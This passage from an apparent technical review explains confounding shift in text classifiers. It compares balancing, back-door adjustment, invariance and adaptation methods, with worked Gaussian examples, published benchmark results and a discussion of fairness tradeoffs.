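The past data should come from the same collection process as the data the classifier will be used on. The 41.1% in SHAC, for example, is not an estimate of how often routine notes mention drug abuse. The periods should also be about as far apart as training and use will be, since a correlation can be stable from month to month and still drift over three years.

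Real periods also differ in p(y) and p(z). If p(x|y,z) stays the same, weighting the classifier's accuracy in each of the four (y, z) cells by that cell's actual share of a period's data gives a realistic forecast of overall accuracy for that period. Repeating the calculation with p(y) and p(z) held fixed shows how much of the change comes from the correlation.

Data from only a few periods understate the range of b. If b varies from year to year without a trend, next year's value has a 2/(n+1) chance of falling outside the range of the last n years, which is one in three after five years. Sampling error, however, widens the observed range. With 100 women per year and a true b of 0.8, each year's estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so the estimates would vary even if b never changed.

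The historical range of b is a poor guide when one event can change the whole relationship. The Liberals governed Canada from 1993 to 2006, so b was 1 in every parliament of that period, and its historical range would have been a single value. Anyone using the classifier could still have foreseen that the government would eventually change. For an attribute like this, the plausible range should include a complete reversal.

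## What the simulation shows about remedies

When b could plausibly move far enough to do harm, the classifier needs a correction. Most proposed corrections belong to four families. Balancing removes the correlation between y and z from the training data. Back-door adjustment gives the classifier z during training and averages over the possible values of z at prediction time. Invariance methods penalize predictions that depend on z. Adaptation keeps using z but re-estimates its correlation with y from new, unlabeled data.

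With unlimited data and a perfect fit, these methods would have the following accuracy in the Gaussian smoking example with b_train = 0.9:

| Method | b_test = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.0% | 82.6% | 72.1% | 61.7% | 51.3% |
| Balancing, back-door adjustment or invariance | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Adaptation | 93.0% | 86.1% | 84.1% | 86.1% | 93.0% |

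The methods in the middle row are all meant to produce the rule that ignores gender. On real data, some come closer to it than others.

### Balancing the training data

Balancing gives each training example the weight

w(y,z) = p(y) p(z) / p(y,z)

Weighting the data makes y and z independent without changing either marginal. Since p(y|z) equals p(y), the attribute term is the same for women and men, and it is zero if half the users smoke. At b_train = 0.9, each conflicting example has a weight of 5 and each aligned example has a weight of 0.56.

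An experimenter can apply these weights to the loss, duplicate examples from the rare cells (upsampling) or delete examples from the common ones (downsampling). Downsampling the 1,000 users in the smoking table leaves 200, with 50 in each cell. Weighting keeps all 1,000, but the 100 conflicting users carry half the total weight, so an average over the weighted data is only about as precise as one over 360 equally weighted users.

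Despite the loss of data, downsampling did best overall when Tan and colleagues compared 18 ways of training BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy (the groups appear to be values of z) after the correlation reversed:

| Dataset | Standard | Upsampling | Downsampling | Best of 15 other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 83% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| MIMIC-Location | 37% | 47% | 47% | 45% |
| HateSpeech | 51% | 58% | 61% | 58% |
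| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 28% | 46% | 51% | 47% |
| MultiNLI | 36% | 56% | 63% | 64% |
| Civilcomments | 51% | 67% | 72% | 67% |

On the first three datasets, the within-source AUPRC results described earlier suggest that downsampling mainly removed an offset that the classifier applied to every example from a given source.

Downsampling every combination of label and attribute to the same size keeps about 40% of these training sets, yet it never did worse than upsampling. A large network can memorize the duplicates that upsampling creates, just as it can memorize examples with high weights.

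The methods that came closest to downsampling also involve some balancing. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer on a balanced subset. LISA trains on blends of two examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels. Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that LISA helps partly because choosing such pairs balances the data.

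#### When the rarest cell is too small

On film reviews, downsampling was about ten points less accurate than the other methods that Landeiro and Culotta tried in 2016. They attribute this to the small number of reviews left for training.

The downsampling discarded more data than necessary because it made all four cells equal in size. Suppose again that 18% of the reviews are about horror films and half are positive. At b_train = 0.9, negative horror reviews make up 1.8% of the training set, so making the cells equal keeps only 7.2% of the set. Even at b_train = 0.5, where there is no correlation to remove, it keeps only 36%. The weighting formula requires only that y and z be independent. Downsampling to make them independent, with horror films still at 18%, would keep 20% of the reviews at b_train = 0.9 and all of them at 0.5.

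The choice of attribute can matter as much as the dataset. On MultiNLI, downsampling gained 27 points when z was the genre. When Sun and colleagues used the presence of negation words as z on the same dataset, downsampling slightly lowered worst-cell accuracy, from 68.6% with standard training to 67.9%, and lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 72.2%. The likely reason is again that making the cells equal in size left too little data.

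Logit adjustment avoids this loss. It trains the network on all the data to predict y and z together, and adjusts each cell's score by the logarithm of the cell's share of the training set, so that common cells have no advantage. Its worst-cell accuracy on the same task was 76.3%.

### Back-door adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta proposed a remedy that needs z during training but not afterwards. It fits a model of p(y|x,z) to the training data. For a new person, whose z is unavailable, it computes

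p̂(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,z) p(z)

where the sum is over the values of z, and p(z) is the share of each value in the training set. The formula comes from causal inference, where it estimates the effect of x on y. They do not interpret it causally here, since using a certain word does not cause anyone to live in New York.

As a formula for p(y|x), this is wrong. The true posterior weights each term by p(z|x), the probability of z given the person's text:

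p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x,z) p(z|x)

Proxy features affect the prediction through these weights. The word "husband" raises the estimated probability that the writer is a woman, and women in the training data are more likely to be smokers. Replacing p(z|x) with p(z) removes this inference but keeps what the text implies about smoking among people of the same gender.

A woman with a score of −0.5 has tweets that sound slightly more like a non-smoker's. With b_train = 0.9, the model gives a woman with this score a 77% probability of smoking and a man 4%. The true posterior for her is also 77%, because her tweets reveal her gender. Back-door adjustment averages the two probabilities to 40% and classifies her as a non-smoker.

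The resulting threshold is the same as for the core-only rule. At a score of zero, the core features favor neither label, so p(y=1|x,z) equals p(y=1|z), and its average over p(z) is p(y=1). If half the users smoke, the averaged probability therefore crosses one half at zero for any value of b_train. But the averaged probabilities are too close to one half. For the woman above, averaging gives 40%, while the core features alone imply 27%.

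#### How strongly to adjust

Averaging removes only the part of gender's effect that the model has assigned to z. Any part assigned to the words stays in the prediction. Landeiro and Culotta therefore added a setting, v, that makes the model rely more on z during training.

The logistic regression has two extra features, one for each value of z. For each person, the feature that matches their z has the value v, and the other is zero. Training penalizes the square of each weight. With v = 10, the model needs a weight a tenth as large as with v = 1 to produce the same effect, so the penalty is a hundredth as large.

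A simplified calculation shows why this matters when there are many proxy words. Suppose that 100 words each reveal gender perfectly, and that the model must produce a gap of 4.39 between the log-odds for women and men. Spreading the gap over 100 small weights adds little penalty, so at v = 1 the solution with the smallest penalty assigns only 2% of the gap to the two z features. That share rises to 67% at v = 10 and 99.5% at v = 100.

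In the Twitter experiment, accuracy under large shifts was flat for v below 0.1, then rose by 15 points and leveled off at about v = 10. At that setting, the weights of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" were close to zero, while those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" had shrunk only a little. As b_train approached 0.1 or 0.9, the share of words whose weights had the wrong sign stayed roughly constant, but it grew for ordinary logistic regression.

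#### Tuning on simulated shifts

A validation set with the training correlation would favor a small v, because using gender improves accuracy there. Landeiro and Culotta instead apply the resampling procedure to the training data:

1. Draw many pairs of tuning and validation sets from the training data, with b between 0.1 and 0.9 in each.
2. Fit a model to each tuning set for every candidate v (1, 10, 100 and 1,000 by default) and compute its F1 score on the matching validation set.
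3. For each v, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these scores.
4. Choose the v with the highest value of μ − σ/λ.

The parameter λ controls how much the choice of v favors high average performance over stable performance. On Twitter, the default λ = 1 led to v = 10, a very large λ to v = 5, and a λ near zero to v = 50. Someone who expects a large shift soon would choose a small λ.

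The same procedure could tune any other remedy or choose between remedies, but it needs enough conflicting examples. The largest set with b = 0.1 that can be drawn from the 1,000 training users at b = 0.9 has 111 users, because each of the two conflicting cells has only 50 users and must supply 45% of the set. The procedure is impossible if the correlation in the training data is perfect, as with the Canadian speeches from a single parliament.

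#### Gains on tweets and speeches

On the Twitter data, when the correlation changed most, accuracy was about 60% with ordinary logistic regression and 81% with back-door adjustment (v = 10). Downsampling did equally well there because that dataset has plenty of users in every cell. When the correlation did not change, back-door adjustment was at most about 2 points less accurate than the best method. A small loss is expected, since ignoring gender in the Gaussian example lowers accuracy by an average of 3.6 points over the same range of correlations.

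On the tweets from Congress, where the correlation was not resampled, the F1 score was about 8 points higher than logistic regression's at a gap of 0.4 and very close to it with no gap.

The Canadian speeches show that the best remedy can depend on the amount of new data. With five speakers from the later parliament, downsampling beat every other method. It can have used at most eight speakers, because the smaller of the two new cells had at most two. Back-door adjustment did badly then because party and government status coincided almost perfectly in its training data, so the model could hardly separate their effects. By 58 new speakers, back-door adjustment had overtaken downsampling, and it finished about one point ahead.

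#### Losses when the old correlation persists

On the clinical notes in SHAC, Ding and colleagues found that back-door adjustment helped or hurt depending on the direction of the shift. As the correlation between hospital and drug abuse weakened and then reversed, adjustment eventually raised AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 with single words as features and by 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT. When the correlation became stronger than in training, adjustment lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02.

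They describe the method as useful only for shifts towards the hospital with fewer positive notes in training, but the accuracy lines suggest a simpler explanation. A classifier that uses the hospital becomes more accurate as the training correlation strengthens, so any remedy that stops it from using the hospital should reduce accuracy for shifts in that direction. If the hospital with more positive notes had been coded as z=1, the reduction would have appeared on the other side of the plot.

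#### Controlling for the wrong attribute

Back-door adjustment can also make a classifier worse when the text contains little information about z. On Yelp, Landeiro and Culotta adjusted for two attributes at once. Adjusting for the location and type of business gave an F1 score up to 15% higher than logistic regression's and never more than 2% lower. Adjusting for the reviewer's gender and the type of business produced the 20% gain mentioned earlier when the correlation with business type changed, but the F1 score was slightly lower than logistic regression's when only the correlation with gender changed.

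Logistic regression had hardly used gender, so there was almost nothing to correct. But the added gender features were correlated with the label in training, and Landeiro and Culotta think the model overfitted to them. They suggest measuring how well the text predicts each attribute and setting v accordingly, so that an attribute a classifier cannot predict from the text would get little or no adjustment.

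Adjusting for several attributes also requires their joint distribution. Counting how often each combination occurs worked for two attributes, but with many attributes some combinations would be missing from the training data. One alternative is to assume the attributes are independent, but that assumption may be false.

#### Errors in z, and no z at all

In a 2017 experiment, Landeiro and Culotta deliberately recorded the wrong gender for some training users. With no errors, back-door adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data with a much weaker correlation. The gain shrank quickly as errors increased. The standard deviation of F1 across shifts was 0.028 with no errors and 0.062 with 20% errors.

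Random errors weaken the recorded correlation in the training data. (In the earlier discussion of recording errors, the true correlation was the weaker one, because the experimenter had selected users by their recorded gender.) If the true correlation is 0.8 and 20% of the values are wrong, the recorded correlation is 0.48. The z features can then account for only 1.05 of the attribute term instead of 2.20, so the classifier still draws the rest from the words.

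The same problem arises when z is missing from the training data and a separate classifier has to predict it. Landeiro and Culotta found a way to repair such predictions, which they call correlation matching. It first estimates the true correlation r from the observed correlation r′:

r = r′ √(1 + V_e/V_z)

Here V_e is the variance of the classifier's errors, estimated by cross-validation, and V_z is the variance of the predicted values minus V_e. For a balanced attribute with a random error rate e, the formula simplifies to r = r′/(1 − 2e). The method then flips individual predictions of z to bring r′ closer to the estimate while keeping the predictions as probable as possible. The published steps start with the most confident predictions, but the stated aim is to flip likely mistakes first, which implies starting with the least confident ones.

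The gender classifier in the Twitter experiment had an F1 score of 0.78. Correlation matching raised the F1 score for location by 10 to 15 points under the largest shifts, about as much as knowing everyone's gender did. A simpler approach, discarding users whose predicted gender was uncertain, raised it by only a few points.

Correlation matching did more harm than good when the F1 score for gender was below about 0.65. On a second dataset, where the task was to identify smokers, correlation matching and back-door adjustment with the true genders each lowered performance by about 5 points when there was no shift.

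#### Fine-tuned networks

The evidence on back-door adjustment for fine-tuned BERT is mixed. Tan and colleagues left it out of their main comparison, saying that it is not meant for networks trained end to end, but they reported these results for the reversed correlation:

| Dataset | Back-door adjustment | Standard, default settings | Standard, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 52% | 85% | 83% |
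| HateSpeech | 53% | 42% | 51% |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 39% | 30% | 28% |
| MultiNLI | 33% | 33% | 36% |
| Civilcomments | 38% | 58% | 51% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison because back-door adjustment also ran with default settings, although those standard runs did not draw equal numbers from each source. Back-door adjustment was better on two datasets, equal on one and much worse on two. The default settings do not penalize large weights, so they lack the mechanism that makes v effective in logistic regression, which may explain part of the failure.

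### Invariance

Here, a classifier f is invariant if f(x) is independent of z given y. This means that among people with the same label, its predictions have the same distribution for every value of z. For example, it is equally likely to classify a smoker correctly whether the smoker is a woman or a man.

Tan and colleagues prove that this makes accuracy constant under confounding shift. The joint probability of a prediction and a label is

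p(f(x), y) = p(y) Σ p(f(x)|y,z) p(z|y)

where the sum is over z. If p(f(x)|y,z) does not depend on z, it can move outside the sum. The remaining terms p(z|y) add up to one, which leaves p(y) p(f(x)|y). Confounding shift changes p(z|y), which is no longer in the expression, so accuracy and average loss stay the same as long as p(y) does. In terms of the accuracy line, a₁₁ equals a₁₀ and a₀₁ equals a₀₀, so the slope is zero.

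A useless classifier that labels everyone a smoker also satisfies the condition. Invariance methods therefore keep the usual loss and add a penalty for dependence on z, and someone has to choose the size of the penalty. When z does not affect the core features, the most accurate invariant classifier is also the best classifier for balanced data, according to results collected by Sun and colleagues, so balancing and invariance have the same goal in that case.

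#### Which condition to impose

The right condition depends on whether the label produces the text or the text produces the label. Veitch and colleagues study classifiers whose predictions would not change if z alone had been different. If the label produces the text, as when smoking leads people to mention lighters, such a classifier satisfies the condition above. If the text produces the label, as when a moderator reads a comment and marks it as toxic, the classifier's predictions may instead have to be independent of z without conditioning on y. Tan and colleagues describe one such case, where a hidden common cause links y and z.

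Imposing the wrong condition can reduce accuracy. At b = 0.9, the core-only rule labels 77% of the women and 23% of the men as smokers because more of the women smoke. Requiring equal percentages for both sexes would exclude this rule. One rule that meets the requirement uses a threshold of +0.87 for women and −0.87 for men. It overcorrects, so its accuracy is only 59.4% when the correlation persists (b_test = 0.9) but 92.7% when it reverses (b_test = 0.1).

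#### Why the measured gains were small

Invariance methods improved little on standard training in the experiments of Tan and colleagues. When the correlation was reversed, CORAL, MMD, DANN, CDANN, CAD and invariant risk minimization changed worst-group accuracy by between −2 and +3 points, averaged over the six datasets, compared with +16 for downsampling.

CORAL, MMD and DANN do not suit this shift because they make the network's internal representations of the two sources similar without regard to the label, which overcorrects in the smoking example. CDANN takes the label into account but did no better.

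Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every setting, and here each source was a setting. In the smoking example, the core features alone do not meet this condition, because a score of zero means a 90% probability of smoking for a woman and 10% for a man. The core features together with gender do meet it, so the method provides no incentive to remove gender.

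Group DRO, which minimizes the loss in the worst group, has a similar problem when the groups are sources. A classifier that uses gender is 93.0% accurate for both women and men, so there is no worse group to improve. With sources as groups, Group DRO did no better than standard training on average. When Sun and colleagues used cells as groups, Group DRO raised worst-cell accuracy from 68.6% to 76.8% on MultiNLI and from 68.2% to 79.7% on CivilComments.

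Tan and colleagues tuned their models in a way that favors models that use the source, which probably also limited how well these methods performed. For MMD, they searched penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 and selected about 0.1 on five of the six datasets. The results are therefore little evidence of how these methods would perform with stronger penalties, which tuning on simulated shifts might have selected.

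#### Editing the trained weights

DualFilter is one of two methods from 2025 that try to remove z from a network after training. It is a form of weight masking that fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained network to predict the label and another to predict the source. It then compares which weights changed most in each copy and sets some of them to zero in the label classifier. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, DualFilter gained 2 points on average over the six datasets. Its largest gain was 4 points, on MultiNLI, and it lost 1 point on SHAC.

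Task arithmetic also uses the weight changes from fine-tuning, but adds or subtracts them instead of masking them. Tan and colleagues plan to include it in their toolkit but give no results for it yet.

### Adapting to the new correlation

Gender remains just as informative after a full reversal, so Sun and colleagues correct the classifier's assumption about the correlation instead of removing z. They train it to predict the label and the attribute together, and then rescale its output:

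p_new(y,z|x) ∝ p_train(y,z|x) × p_new(y,z) / p_train(y,z)

Summing the result over z gives the prediction for y. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if p(x|y,z) has not changed. In the Gaussian example, it replaces the attribute term from training with the correct one for the new data.

The rescaling is essential. Landeiro and Culotta had earlier tested a method that predicts y and z together and sums over z without rescaling. The sum reproduces p(y|x) with the training correlation still in it, and on Twitter the method's average accuracy was 4 to 8 points below that of the other methods.

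#### Estimating the cell shares without labels

The new cell shares, p_new(y,z), are unknown, because the new data have neither labels nor attributes. Sun and colleagues estimate them with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the cell shares from the training data.
2. For each new input, use the formula above with the current shares to compute the probability that it belongs to each cell.
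3. Average these probabilities over all the new inputs to get new shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares stop changing.

This works because the correlation affects how features occur together. In the smoking example, the average score among women is 2b − 1, which is +0.8 at b = 0.9 and −0.8 at b = 0.1. We can tell from the tweets who is a woman, so we can estimate b from the women's average score. With 100 new women and b = 0.1, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.03 if their labels were available.

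If both marginals are known to be stable, only b is unknown, so the estimate should be more reliable. Sun and colleagues derive a version that holds p(y) fixed but do not use it in their experiments.

#### The U-shaped curve

When Sun and colleagues varied the test correlation on colored digits and chest X-rays, AUC stayed roughly constant with downsampling and logit adjustment, unlike with standard training. Adaptation produced a U-shaped AUC curve, matching those two methods at zero correlation and exceeding them on both sides, as in the bottom row of the Gaussian table. The curve was closer to the ideal when the shares were estimated from 512 unlabeled images than from 64.

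The classifier's probabilities have to be well calibrated. Without a calibration step, AUC on the X-rays was lower and more variable, and there was a large gap between adapting with estimated shares and adapting with the true ones. Poor calibration therefore seems to interfere mainly with step 2 of the algorithm.

Results on standard benchmarks were less consistent. Adaptation raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% on Waterbirds, where the mix of cells changes a lot between training and test. It made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, where the mix hardly changes. On CivilComments it scored 85.0%, below the 88.0% for standard training, even though the mix changes there too.

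Adaptation can also go wrong when p(x|y,z) changes. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that smokers switch to vaping and their average score falls to +0.5, while b stays at 0.9. The women's average score drops from 0.8 to 0.35, the same average that a fall in b to 0.675 would produce. If the classifier adapts to that value, its accuracy for women drops from 89.7% to 80.0%. EM would make a smaller error because it uses the whole distribution of scores, not just the average, but it would also underestimate b. A classifier that had not adapted would do better.

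### Should a classifier use z?

A classifier that does not use z loses useful evidence whenever z is correlated with the label. Some researchers object that an X-ray model containing information about a patient's sex could make biased predictions. Sun and colleagues reply that the same information lets the model adjust to populations with a different mix of patients, which can benefit every group.

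The objection from fairness is that adaptation improves the average partly at the expense of people who differ from the rest of their group. At b_test = 0.9, the two approaches would make these errors among 1,000 users:

| | Errors on 900 aligned users | Errors on 100 conflicting users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gender | 143 | 16 | 159 |
| Use gender with the correct b | 16 | 54 | 70 |

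A classifier that uses gender avoids more than half of the errors, but it misclassifies most women who don't smoke and most men who do. Sun and colleagues' logit-adjusted models showed a similar tradeoff on CelebA. Before adaptation, they were 84.7% accurate in their worst cell, presumably blond men. After they adapted to a test set in which that cell is rare, their accuracy there fell to 51.3%, while it rose to about 98% and 99% in the two largest cells.

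Sun and colleagues accept that some uses of z are forbidden or objectionable no matter how accurate the predictions are, and say that anyone who uses a sensitive attribute should check that using it is beneficial. The objection is weaker when z is a scanner model or a film genre. But a hospital that wants every patient to have the same chance of a correct diagnosis, whichever scanner produced the image, would still have to accept lower average accuracy.

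Adaptation also needs a batch of recent data, and the estimate of b becomes outdated if the correlation keeps changing. If the correlation drifts gradually and unlabeled inputs arrive steadily, a hospital could re-estimate b every month. If the correlation might reverse between batches, a classifier that ignores z is safer, because after a reversal an adapted classifier would do as badly as an uncorrected one.
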